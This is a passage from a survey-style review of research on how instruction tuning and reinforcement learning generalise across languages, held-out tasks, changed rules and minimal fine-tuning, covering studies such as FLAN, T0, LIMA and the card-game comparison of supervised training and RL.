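Chirkova and Nikoulina found that wrong-language replies were rare even after English-only tuning, which seems to contradict this. The training settings may explain the difference. Kew and colleagues trained for 2,000 updates of 64 sequences each, or dozens of passes over 3,200 conversations, and Chirkova and Nikoulina saw models overfit to English when the dataset was small. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, used 52,000 English examples and still got many replies in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute their better result to tuning the learning rate carefully.

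Chen and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5, as the judge, sometimes gave high marks to answers in the wrong language, despite instructions to consider the language. When they set the score of every such answer to zero, the scores of models tuned only on English fell far more than any others. Scores fell much less for models tuned on a multilingual mixture of the same size, even though its non-English part was machine-translated.

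### Forty examples in other languages

Even smaller amounts of multilingual data can help. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tuned Google's PaLM 2, which had learned from text in hundreds of languages. They had 4,640 English instructions with responses and translated them into 11 other languages. To score a model in a given language, they compared its responses with those of a model tuned entirely on that language:

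$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of instructions}}$$

The score includes the target-language comparison, and 50 means that the two models are level. A larger PaLM 2 model picked the winners, and it agreed with people 75% to 79.5% of the time in the four languages the researchers checked.

Tuning on any one of the 12 languages produced some ability to follow instructions in the others. English gave the highest average score, and Italian and Spanish were also consistently high. Hindi gave the lowest average, but the model tuned on it still scored over 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

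The researchers then replaced 1% of the English examples, about 40, with three or four examples in each of the 11 other languages. Scores in those languages improved markedly. In a second experiment, they drew the non-English examples from only five languages, and scores also rose in six languages absent from the tuning data. When they instead split the whole training set evenly between three or four languages, the model came close to a score of 50 in languages it hadn't been tuned on. Adding more languages didn't seem to help further.

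The rule about reply language can't explain these gains. Shaham and colleagues read through the responses and found that PaLM 2 consistently answered in the language of the instruction, whichever single language they had tuned it on. They suggest that this is due to its multilingual pretraining. The 40 examples must have improved something else about the responses, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

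### Adding a language without adding content

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding a language. If researchers replace English examples with Spanish ones, a change in the model's English performance could come from the added Spanish or from the reduced English. If they keep the English examples and add new Spanish ones, the model sees new problems as well as a new language.

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) avoided both difficulties by using parallel data, in which every language has translations of the same examples. Their mathematics training set had 10,000 word problems with worked solutions in each language. To add Bengali, they kept all the English problems and included their Bengali translations. This kept the amount of English constant and added no new problems, so any improvement should come from the additional language.

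They trained five base models on each of 22 mixtures of up to ten languages, for two tasks, giving 220 runs in total. The models came from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. The tasks were mathematics and API calling, in which a model turns a user's request into a command for another program. A correct call needed the right function name, the right argument names and the exact values. None of the functions in the test appeared in training.

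The table shows what happened when the researchers added one language to English. The gains are medians, in percentage points, over English-only training.

| Language of the test | Gain in API calling | Gain in mathematics | Comparisons in which two languages beat English alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% |
| Another non-English language | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% |

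Training on Spanish problems should help with Spanish problems. The gains in the other rows are more interesting because the model saw no new content and no additional examples in the test language. These gains are small, and adding a language failed to help in about a quarter of the comparisons. The mathematics test has only 250 problems, which gives a single score a standard error of around three points, so the evidence is the pattern over many runs.

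Even with parallel data, training on two languages doubles the number of examples and presents each problem in two forms. The researchers trained for up to six passes over the data and kept the best checkpoint, which makes it less likely that the English-only models were undertrained. But they didn't test English paraphrases as the second form, so some of the gain might come from rewording rather than from the second language.

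Adding more training languages kept improving scores in languages with little text online, such as Swahili, while scores in Spanish and Japanese levelled off. The exception was the smallest model, which got slightly worse at API calling after four or five languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested whether training on a variety of languages could replace training on the test language. They compared models trained on English plus the test language with models trained on more languages but not the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, models trained on six or nine other languages were never worse by a statistically significant margin. In the languages with little text online, models trained on nine others matched those trained on the test language in 62.5% of cases and never beat them.

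### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

Dhaliwal and colleagues used supervised training. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, asked the same kind of question about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more probable. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion weights separately in each of 11 languages, on program-generated logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles.

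The table shows some of the average gains, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Trained in | Tested in English | French | Japanese | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Bengali | 21.9 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 23.1 | 19.9 |
| The test language | 25.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 31.2 | 32.2 |

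Most of the gain carried over for every training language. English was an unexceptional training language, and in these averages some other language transferred better than English to each of the ten non-English training languages. But the differences were often only a point or two, and the researchers ran each training set-up once. On 30 kinds of puzzle left out of training, the gains were much smaller, roughly 5 to 11 points, and training in the test language was no longer reliably best.

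The models in this comparison also earned a bonus for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the puzzle. On puzzles in languages they hadn't trained on, they reasoned in English about 90% of the time. A model therefore only had to understand a puzzle in Swahili, not reason in Swahili, to benefit from its training. This probably makes transfer look easier than it would be for a task such as writing a letter in Swahili.

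In other runs, Dobler and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the prompt. This lowered accuracy in the training languages by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. It also led to behaviour much like the wrong-language replies described above. If a model is trained only on Thai puzzles, the reward doesn't distinguish reasoning in Thai from reasoning in the language of the prompt. On puzzles in new languages, models trained in a single language reasoned in that language 51% of the time and in the language of the prompt 35% of the time. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently used the language of the prompt, even when they hadn't trained on it. The same ambiguity therefore arises under reinforcement learning and with languages other than English, and training on more languages again resolves it.

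Some severe losses are not visible in the averages. Three Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained scored 12 to 16 points lower on difficult mathematics in the language of the new training, and 14 to 21 points lower in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this. The same models lost much of their ability to solve puzzles with English content after training in Swahili or Telugu, but not after training in any other language. The researchers think the damage might have been smaller if they had included a penalty for drifting from the original model, as InstructGPT's training did.

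Both 2026 studies measure whether an answer is correct, not how well a model follows open-ended instructions. A model that gets better at sums in Swahili won't necessarily write a better email for a Swahili speaker. The older experiments tested open-ended requests, but on models that are now several generations old.

### Tool calls with arguments in the wrong language

Wrong-language output causes a more practical problem when a model operates other software. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who asks in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to an order. The model chooses the right function but enters "gluten-free bread". A person reading the call would see that the model had understood the request, but a Spanish ordering system may not recognise the English phrase.

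The researchers translated an English benchmark of such calls into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. They tested Qwen2.5 models, which are older than those in the other 2026 studies. On Spanish requests for functions mostly absent from the training data, the 14-billion-weight model chose the right function and argument names 94.6% of the time. It did this and also put the values in the right language only 45.9% of the time. The researchers had picked out the 16% of cases in which the language of the values mattered or the model had already got it wrong, so this failure rate is not typical.

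Chauhan and colleagues then trained the model on Spanish alone. Its average language consistency in Italian, Dutch and French rose from 45.6% to 57.9% with supervised training and to 57.7% with GRPO. These averages are practically equal, although they describe GRPO as generalising better. Results for individual languages partly support this, since supervised training made Dutch slightly worse (55.2% to 53.3%) while GRPO improved all three. In their comparison of model sizes, consistency in Spanish itself reached over 70% with either method, so perhaps half of the improvement carried over to the other languages.

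Transfer was less complete here than Kew and colleagues saw from adding a single language. The training was entirely in Spanish, so the data fitted the rule "write the values in Spanish" as well as the rule "write them in the user's language". The researchers conclude that the model learned the general rule through GRPO, but its score below 60% in the other languages suggests that it learned the rule only partly.

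Their result suggests another explanation for the API-calling gains that Dhaliwal and colleagues found. That benchmark also required exact values, and its translations put some of them into the user's language. Part of the 9.27-point gain may therefore come from models learning to write values in the right language rather than understanding the request better.

Wrong-language output also occurs in a newer model. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, asked a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 2025 to rewrite toxic sentences in neutral words. Before any further training, it often translated the sentences into English without being asked. All these measurements come from open models of at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show how often the largest commercial models of 2026 make the same mistake.

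### Harmful text and reward models

Edman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training on English data about harmful content helps in other languages. They trained Qwen3 on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets, most of which are for judging whether a text is hateful or offensive. They then tested it on texts in other languages but kept the instructions in English.

The full training made the model worse at recognising hate speech in other languages. It did particularly badly on slurs, which differ from language to language, and in Arabic and Hindi. Training on only 1,000 examples from each dataset roughly preserved its performance on ordinary classification and mostly improved it on a set of targeted test cases. So more English data isn't always better for transfer. Although Chirkova and Nikoulina found 1,000 examples too few, hundreds of thousands were too many here,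 at least for a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

Performance at rewriting toxic sentences in other languages improved after either amount of English training. One possible reason is that a good rewrite keeps most of the original words, so a model that has learned to edit lightly will also stay in the original language.

These results concern whether models recognise other people's hate speech, so they don't show whether a model trained in English to avoid toxic output would also avoid it in Hindi. The poor results on slurs are a reason for caution, because a model can hardly avoid a word on purpose if it doesn't recognise it as offensive.

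In RLHF, both the reward model and the model it trains have to generalise. If developers fit a reward model to English preferences and then use it to score responses in Thai, it might reward the qualities people want or merely features that accompanied those qualities in English. Dobler and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program to check the answers. They state that they did not study reward models, so the strong transfer they found may not hold for RLHF. Clymer and colleagues' tests are more relevant here because they evaluate reward models, including on responses in Spanish.

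### What predicts transfer

The best supported predictor of transfer is how much of the test language the model saw in pretraining. Kew and colleagues tested Llama 2 in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were rare in its pretraining data. Multilingual tuning got the model to reply in the right language, as judged by a language classifier, but the replies were mostly nonsense. This fits hypothesis (b), which predicts poor transfer to such languages, but it isn't strong support, because a model that can barely write Icelandic would fail whichever hypothesis were true.

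Pretraining coverage is much less useful for predicting which language to train on. Shaham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between a language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining documents, leaving out English, and how well tuning on that language transferred to others. They tested so few languages that this correlation is consistent with no relationship.

The evidence conflicts on whether instruction following transfers better between similar languages. Chen and colleagues report that English-tuned models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, and they attribute the difference to how close each language is to English. For BLOOM, one of the models they tested, the amount of each language in the pretraining data explains the difference equally well. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that about 16% of its pretraining sentences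 were French and 13% Spanish, but only 0.05% were Bulgarian and 0.03% Russian, both included by accident. Chinese was included deliberately, and after full fine-tuning BLOOM was not far behind in Chinese.

Shaham and colleagues tested similarity more directly with four Slavic languages. Serbian and Croatian speakers can largely understand each other, yet training in one did not help the other more than it helped the rest. A shared alphabet made no clear difference either. In Dobler and colleagues' experiment, however, Spanish was the best outside training language for French and Italian, and Chinese was the best for Japanese. Bengali and Telugu were the best for each other, although they belong to different language families and use different scripts. Similarity may matter more for puzzles with exact answers than for open-ended requests, but the experiments also differ in their models and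 training methods, so this is only a guess.

Variety among the training languages helps more consistently. Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted a regression to all their results to separate the effect of the number of training languages from the effect of including the test language. Including the test language added about 9 points of accuracy, and going from one training language to ten added between 3 and 4 more, by the fitted formula. A developer who can't collect data in every language therefore gains something from covering a few varied languages, and gains most by including the low-resource languages that users will need.

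## Held-out tasks, code and summarisation

Tasks are harder to vary in a controlled way than languages. In 2021, two groups of researchers each sorted existing language datasets by kind of task, fine-tuned a model on some kinds and tested it on the rest. These experiments produced the FLAN and T0 collections, which OpenAI later compared with InstructGPT's data.

### Leaving out a whole kind of task

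Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, sentiment analysis and answering questions from memory. They wrote ten instructions for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion. For each group they tested, they tuned a separate copy of a base model with 137 billion parameters on the other groups.

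Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, instead trained a single model, T0, with four kinds of task left out at once. One was natural language inference, the XNLI task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, which they chose partly because most people can do it without practice. The others were sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences).

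The table shows accuracy on some of the held-out datasets before and after tuning. Each accuracy is the median over several prompt wordings.

| Held-out task | Dataset | Guessing | Before tuning | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | RTE | 50% | 51.8% | 81.2% |
| Inference | ANLI, third round | 33% | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| Sentence completion | StoryCloze | 50% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| Sentence completion | HellaSwag | 25% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
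| Coreference | Winogrande | 50% | 50.7% | 60.5% |
| Word sense | WiC | 50% | 50.2% | 57.2% |

The untuned model scored close to chance on all six, and tuning on other tasks improved every score. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many weights. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using whichever instruction had worked best on separate development data.

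The gains were very uneven, though, and the HellaSwag result fits poorly with hypothesis (a), that tuning brings out a general notion of following instructions. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts and left only the unfinished passage, T0's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. T0 therefore had an ability that it didn't use when the prompt included instructions. Similarly, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, most of which amount to finishing a sentence. Wei and colleagues argue that an instruction adds nothing when the task is already what a base model does.

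On other tasks the instructions mattered. Wei and colleagues also tuned models on bare inputs and outputs, and on inputs labelled only with the name of the task and dataset. Both did much worse on held-out tasks than the model tuned with instructions, so practice at many tasks doesn't fully explain FLAN's results. Part of the gap may come from the test, where the model tuned on bare inputs was given instructions for the first time. Sanh and colleagues were more cautious about the cause, and claimed only that training with prompts works. They noted that earlier experiments had cast doubt on whether the meaning of a prompt matters much.

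Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up the models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues found that T0 improved on its base model even in a version with 3 billion weights. They suggest that their model's different pretraining or their more varied prompts explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

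### When is a task new?

Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data included nothing from its group. This is stricter than leaving out only that dataset, but it works only if the groups are separate.

Learning to identify paraphrases gives a model some practice at inference, because two sentences are paraphrases if each implies the other. Wei and colleagues therefore left paraphrase datasets out of FLAN's training when they tested it on inference, but Sanh and colleagues kept them in T0's. A member of Sanh's team read through two inference datasets and found almost no pairs in which the first sentence both implied and paraphrased the second. The team also cited earlier work in which training on paraphrases first had lowered a model's score on RTE. FLAN's large gains on inference without paraphrase data support their view that this overlap wasn't the main cause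 of T0's success.

Other overlaps are harder to remove. Sanh and colleagues sorted datasets mostly by format, so multiple-choice questions about science and about everyday life counted as one task. They acknowledged that question-answering datasets can contain examples of other tasks. Every question in ReCoRD, for instance, amounts to working out what a phrase refers to, which is coreference. They kept ReCoRD out of T0's training but could not inspect every other dataset for similar questions. A good score on a held-out task may therefore partly reflect training on examples of that task in other datasets.

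Sanh and colleagues suspect that models also practise some tasks during pretraining, because ordinary web pages include things like trivia questions with answers. They searched T0's pretraining text for passages from the tests and found matches for about 9% of the HellaSwag examples they checked, but for only 6 of 1,000 ANLI hypotheses, the sentences whose truth the model has to judge. T0 can't have copied many of its ANLI answers from that text, but the search couldn't show how often the text contained other inference problems. The results are therefore compatible with hypothesis (b), that tuning only gets the model to answer.

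### From English instructions to code

T0 also provides a small quantitative test of transfer to code, which InstructGPT's answer about a Python function only illustrated. Sanh and colleagues excluded programming languages from the training prompts and tested T0 on tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems, including one that requires matching code to an English description. On this task, the base model scored 18.3% and T0 scored 36.7%. Two further versions, trained on more English datasets, scored 53.3% and 58.3%.

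English instructions can therefore improve performance on questions about code. But all four scores are multiples of 1/60, so the test probably has only 60 questions, which gives each score a standard error of around six points. Many of the added datasets were also multiple-choice tests, so the later versions may have become better at choosing between options rather than at reading code.

Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, tested what instructions about code add. Programmers who use Git save each change to their code with a short message describing it, so the message can serve as an instruction and the changed code as the response. The researchers collected 4 terabytes of these changes in 350 programming languages, tuned the 16-billion-weight code model StarCoder, and compared the results with those from other instruction data, human-written and machine-generated. Their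 best model solved 46.2% of the Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark at the first attempt, a record at the time for models not trained on OpenAI's outputs.

They also extended HumanEval to writing, repairing and explaining code in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. Their models did better on it overall than any others with permissive licences. This doesn't show that tuning on Python helps with Rust, because a collection covering 350 languages almost certainly includes both. A test of transfer between programming languages would need to leave some out of the tuning data, as the experiments with human languages did.

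Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) suggests that performance on code depends largely on ability rather than on instruction tuning. Meta trained Llama 2 further on code and released general, Python and instruction-following versions. The Python version with 7 billion weights wasn't tuned to follow instructions, but it beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on two sets of Python problems, so the extra training on code made up for a tenfold difference in size. All versions also beat every other public model on MultiPL-E, which covers many programming languages. Specialising in Python therefore did not destroy the model's ability in other languages, though it had learned those languages beforehand.

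Developers now include code in most stages of training, so a recent model's coding skill is weak evidence of what English instructions alone would achieve. Two experiments tested transfer in the other direction, from code to other tasks. Hewitt and colleagues tuned a model on Python alone, and Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on code and tested them on history.

### Summarising news after training on Reddit

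Summarisation was in T0's training data, as it was in InstructGPT's, but researchers can still keep the task and change the material. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and then tested it on news articles. They compared three methods:

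- **Supervised tuning** used the human-written summaries alone.
- **RLHF** trained the supervised model further with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons.
- **Best-of-16** generated 16 summaries with the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary written by a person. RLHF beat supervised tuning on both Reddit posts and news. The researchers also measured the generalisation gap, which is a model's score on familiar material minus its score on new material. The gap was about the same for all three methods, so RLHF improved the summaries but did not reduce the drop in score on new material.

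Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on both Reddit posts and news. It involves no reinforcement learning, so the reward model is enough to explain the improvement over supervised tuning here. The reward model generalised well, matching human preferences 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, where people also agree less with one another.

A small check with human judges weakens the result for news. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time. The human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. Kirk and colleagues consider the overall agreement between GPT-4 and people good, and 25 articles are too few to settle the matter. Still, some of RLHF's advantage on news may come from using GPT-4 as the judge.

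Kirk and colleagues also tested models that others had tuned to follow general instructions. They used new instructions like those in training, a mixture from other public datasets, and requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining how it ended and discussing its significance. All three methods had similar gaps on the public mixture, but the RLHF model lost much less than the supervised one on the multi-step requests. The researchers suggest that the advantage of RLHF grows as requests become less like the training data. However, one such test can't establish a trend, and multi-step requests may suit RLHF for some other reason.

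### Loss of variety in the output

RLHF also made the summariser's output more uniform. To measure this, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. If $O_i$ is the set of summaries of post $i$ and $D$ is a measure of how varied a set of texts is, the model's diversity for a given input is

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i)$$

The researchers used three versions of $D$, based on the variety of word sequences, the similarity of overall meaning, and how often sentences in the summaries contradicted or implied each other. RLHF greatly reduced diversity by the first two measures but made no meaningful difference by the third. They also collected one summary of each post and measured the diversity of the whole collection. RLHF reduced this only slightly, so the model had a mild tendency to write similar text whatever the post was about.

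A stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised model reduced both variety and quality, though it might be expected to restore the lost variety. For general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful loss of variety, but they doubt that their measures suit long responses.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of such uniformity. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that an OpenAI model with only supervised tuning, on highly rated samples, chose words more predictably than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models were even less predictable than base models. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each step of training and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect different kinds of diversity.

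### Counting instructions

Long Ouyang guessed that InstructGPT generalised because its training prompts were varied. The 2021 experiments give this some support. FLAN's average score on held-out tasks kept rising as Wei and colleagues went from one group of training tasks to seven, except when they added sentiment analysis. T0 improved on most held-out datasets when Sanh and colleagues raised the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7, with the amount of training unchanged. However, FLAN gained almost nothing from extra wordings, and Sanh and colleagues suspect this is because its templates were too alike.

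The variety of natural-language tasks is hard to measure because nobody can say exactly how many different tasks a dataset contains. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem by using rules for rewriting strings of letters. Each instruction is one rule. A follow-up paper, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), gives the example "replace aa with bac", which turns caaba into cbacba. If a string contains several matches, only the leftmost one changes. In a harder version, the model must also return the string unchanged when the rule doesn't apply, for example when the rule replaces bb and the string is caaba.

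The rules are simple, but an ordered list of them is a Markov algorithm, which repeatedly applies the first rule that fits. Such algorithms can carry out any computation, so a model that could reliably apply any rule it was given could run any program, one step at a time.

In this setting the researchers can count the distinct instructions exactly, vary that number, and test on rules they know are new. They concluded that the diversity of instructions drives generalisation to unseen tasks. A later paper, *Only-IF* (2024), calls the effect decisive. The comparison with chat assistants is limited because every new rule has the same form as the old ones and spells out exactly what to do, so the experiment is closer to testing an unseen constraint than an unfamiliar kind of request.

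### A card game with a changed rule

A more worrying failure occurs when the task stays the same but the prompt changes one of its rules. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied this with a card game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values, using each card once, to make 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

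With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer under the training rule, which counts the king as 10, is $(10 \times 3 - 6) \times 1 = 24$. Under the new rule the king is worth 13, and a correct answer is $(13 - 6 + 1) \times 3 = 24$. A model that still gives the first answer fails, because the king is no longer worth 10.

The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.2 that had already received some supervised training on the game. They then gave it either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. They did the same with a navigation task, in which the model learned to give turns as compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved or navigation steps correct under the new rules.

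| Task | Starting model | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The clearest collapse is in navigation. In one published failure, the prompt allows only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right", and the route begins with a right turn to face northwest. The model responds with a turn to "northwest", the kind of word it had always used in training, even though the permitted word "right" was in the same sentence.

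The card results are harder to interpret. Even after reinforcement learning, the model solved only 15% of hands in text, and much of the gain depended on letting it retry each hand after a program reported its errors. With one such check, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten. The new rule also required sums with numbers above 10, which had never appeared in training, so a model could use the right card values and still get the arithmetic wrong. The example prompts printed in the paper set the face cards at 11, 12 and 13, but a line about the answer's format still counts them as 10. This inconsistency may be a mistake in the figures, and it wouldn't explain the difference between the two training methods.

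Chu and colleagues considered whether more varied data would help. They ran supervised training on imperfect attempts that included the program's error messages, and performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from supervised training itself and not from the data. But their data varied the attempts without varying the value of a face card.

### Replies to Chu and colleagues

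Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to that unvarying rule. They reproduced the failure with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained the Sokoban models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and tested them with instructions to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. Most responses followed the new instructions early in training, but that share fell sharply as training went on. The models had therefore been able to follow the instructions, and tuning made them stop.

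To check whether the models were still using the old rule, the researchers built a "fake" test in which the prompt gives a new rule but the scorer applies the old one, so a model does well only by ignoring the new rule. After supervised training, Llama scored 68% on the fake card game, close to its 71% on the ordinary one, and both models scored at least 90% on fake Sokoban. But Qwen scored 1% on the fake card game and 23% when the prompt made every face card worth 5, so it was at least partly using the new rule.

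To remedy this, the researchers changed the rule during training. They gave the face cards different values, such as 8 for all of them or 7, 8 and 9, and replaced the Sokoban commands with random words in each example. If a king is always worth 10, the data fits both "a king is 10" and "a king is worth what the prompt states", but once the value changes, only the second fits. Adding Spanish to English tuning data removes the same kind of ambiguity.

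The table shows Llama's success rates on the card game. "With reasoning" means that the training responses included worked steps before the answer.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Supervised, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% |
| Supervised, one rule, with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% |
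| Supervised, varied rules, with reasoning | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% |

Varying the rules largely solved the problem when face cards were worth 5. On Chu and colleagues' own test, where they were worth 11, 12 and 13, it barely helped until the researchers added reasoning. As the last column shows, models trained without reasoning also failed when ordinary hands contained large numbers. This suggests that the original card test did not separate failure to read the rule from failure at unfamiliar arithmetic.

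Reasoning alone did almost as well as both changes together on cards, perhaps because a model that writes out the value of each card has to use the prompt. It was less reliable in Sokoban. When the commands were replaced with arbitrary symbols, Qwen succeeded 22% of the time if it had been trained with reasoning and fixed commands, and 100% if it had been trained with reasoning and varied commands.

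Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised training can match reinforcement learning, given the right data. But their best supervised models imitated worked reasoning from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct responses. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, which probably inflates all the figures somewhat.

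They tested another explanation, that reinforcement learning generalises better because it changes the model less. Penalising changes from the original model during supervised training helped the model follow changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did.

Two other papers examine the role of training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that process images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples for supervised training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied supervised training on long worked reasoning. They found that performance in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and improved with further training, so a researcher who stopped early would see only the fall. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, longer training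 on bare answers made models worse at following new rules, so the benefit of longer training probably depends on what the examples contain. Ren and colleagues report that training on checked reasoning improved performance across subjects, whereas training on poor solutions reduced it. They also found that the models became less safe even as their reasoning improved.

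## How little fine-tuning is enough

The experiments on languages and tasks changed what the fine-tuning data covered. Hewitt and colleagues instead took away parts of the tuning to see whether models would still follow instructions. They removed the instructions from the data, then cut the data down to a single kind of task, and finally replaced training with three handwritten rules. The models still followed instructions to some degree each time, except after training on chess games.

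### A thousand examples

In 2023, the LIMA team got strong results by tuning a base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses, far fewer than InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations. A thousand examples can't cover every kind of request, so the result seemed to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the broad version of hypothesis (b). However, Chirkova and Nikoulina found that such a small set was much less effective outside English.

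In another early result, Bill Yuchen Lin and others reported in 2024 that a base model would have made 77.7% of the token choices in a good response. Hewitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how. The comparison also favours the base model, because at each step it continues from a good response so far, when on its own it might go wrong at the first word.

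### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues' first experiment used what they call response tuning. They kept LIMA's responses and the chat markers but replaced every instruction with an empty string, so training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid \text{empty string})$$

This data can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but not which response belongs to which instruction. If the tuned model gives a recipe when asked for one, it must have learned that link elsewhere.

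The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 in this way on LIMA's 1,030 training examples. They used AlpacaEval to compare each tuned model with the same base model tuned on the full pairs. In this benchmark, a language model picks the better of two responses, and the scores are corrected for its bias towards long ones. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The researchers repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

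The response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of comparisons, while the untuned Llama won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. So the instructions in the training data helped, but most of the improvement over the untuned models came without them.

Response tuning might still have given the model information about instructions in two ways. The chat markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", which could suggest a conversation to the model. When the meaningless labels A and B replaced them, response-tuned Llama still won 41.8% of the time. Some responses also begin by restating the question, which would show the model how an answer relates to something like an instruction. GPT-4 found 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the opening. OLMo's win rate was 43.3% after training on the edited set, almost the same as before, though it varied more between training runs.

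### Ranking responses before any tuning

Base models may already link instructions to responses but still not respond properly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is because a base model assigns the right response more probability than other responses, but assigns still more to text that isn't a response, such as another question.

They tested the first part of this directly. Take two unrelated pairs, an instruction $x$ with its response $y$ and an instruction $x'$ with its response $y'$. A model has what they call the response-ranking capability for this case if

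$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x) > p_{\theta}(y' \mid x)$$

On examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction-response pairs, the base Llama gave the right response a higher probability than a wrong one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version and 50% for guessing. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Tuning did not improve the ranking in either model. Response tuning could work simply by making all good responses more probable, so that the right one becomes more probable than competing text and remains more probable than the wrong ones.

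The base models pass this test of hypothesis (b), but it is not a demanding one. A request for tiramisu and a recipe for tiramisu share a topic and several words, so a model could often rank the two responses correctly by matching topics. A harder test would compare two responses on the same topic, only one of which follows the instruction. The inequality also does not adjust for length. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a short wrong response can get a higher probability than a long right one, which probably explains some of the failures.

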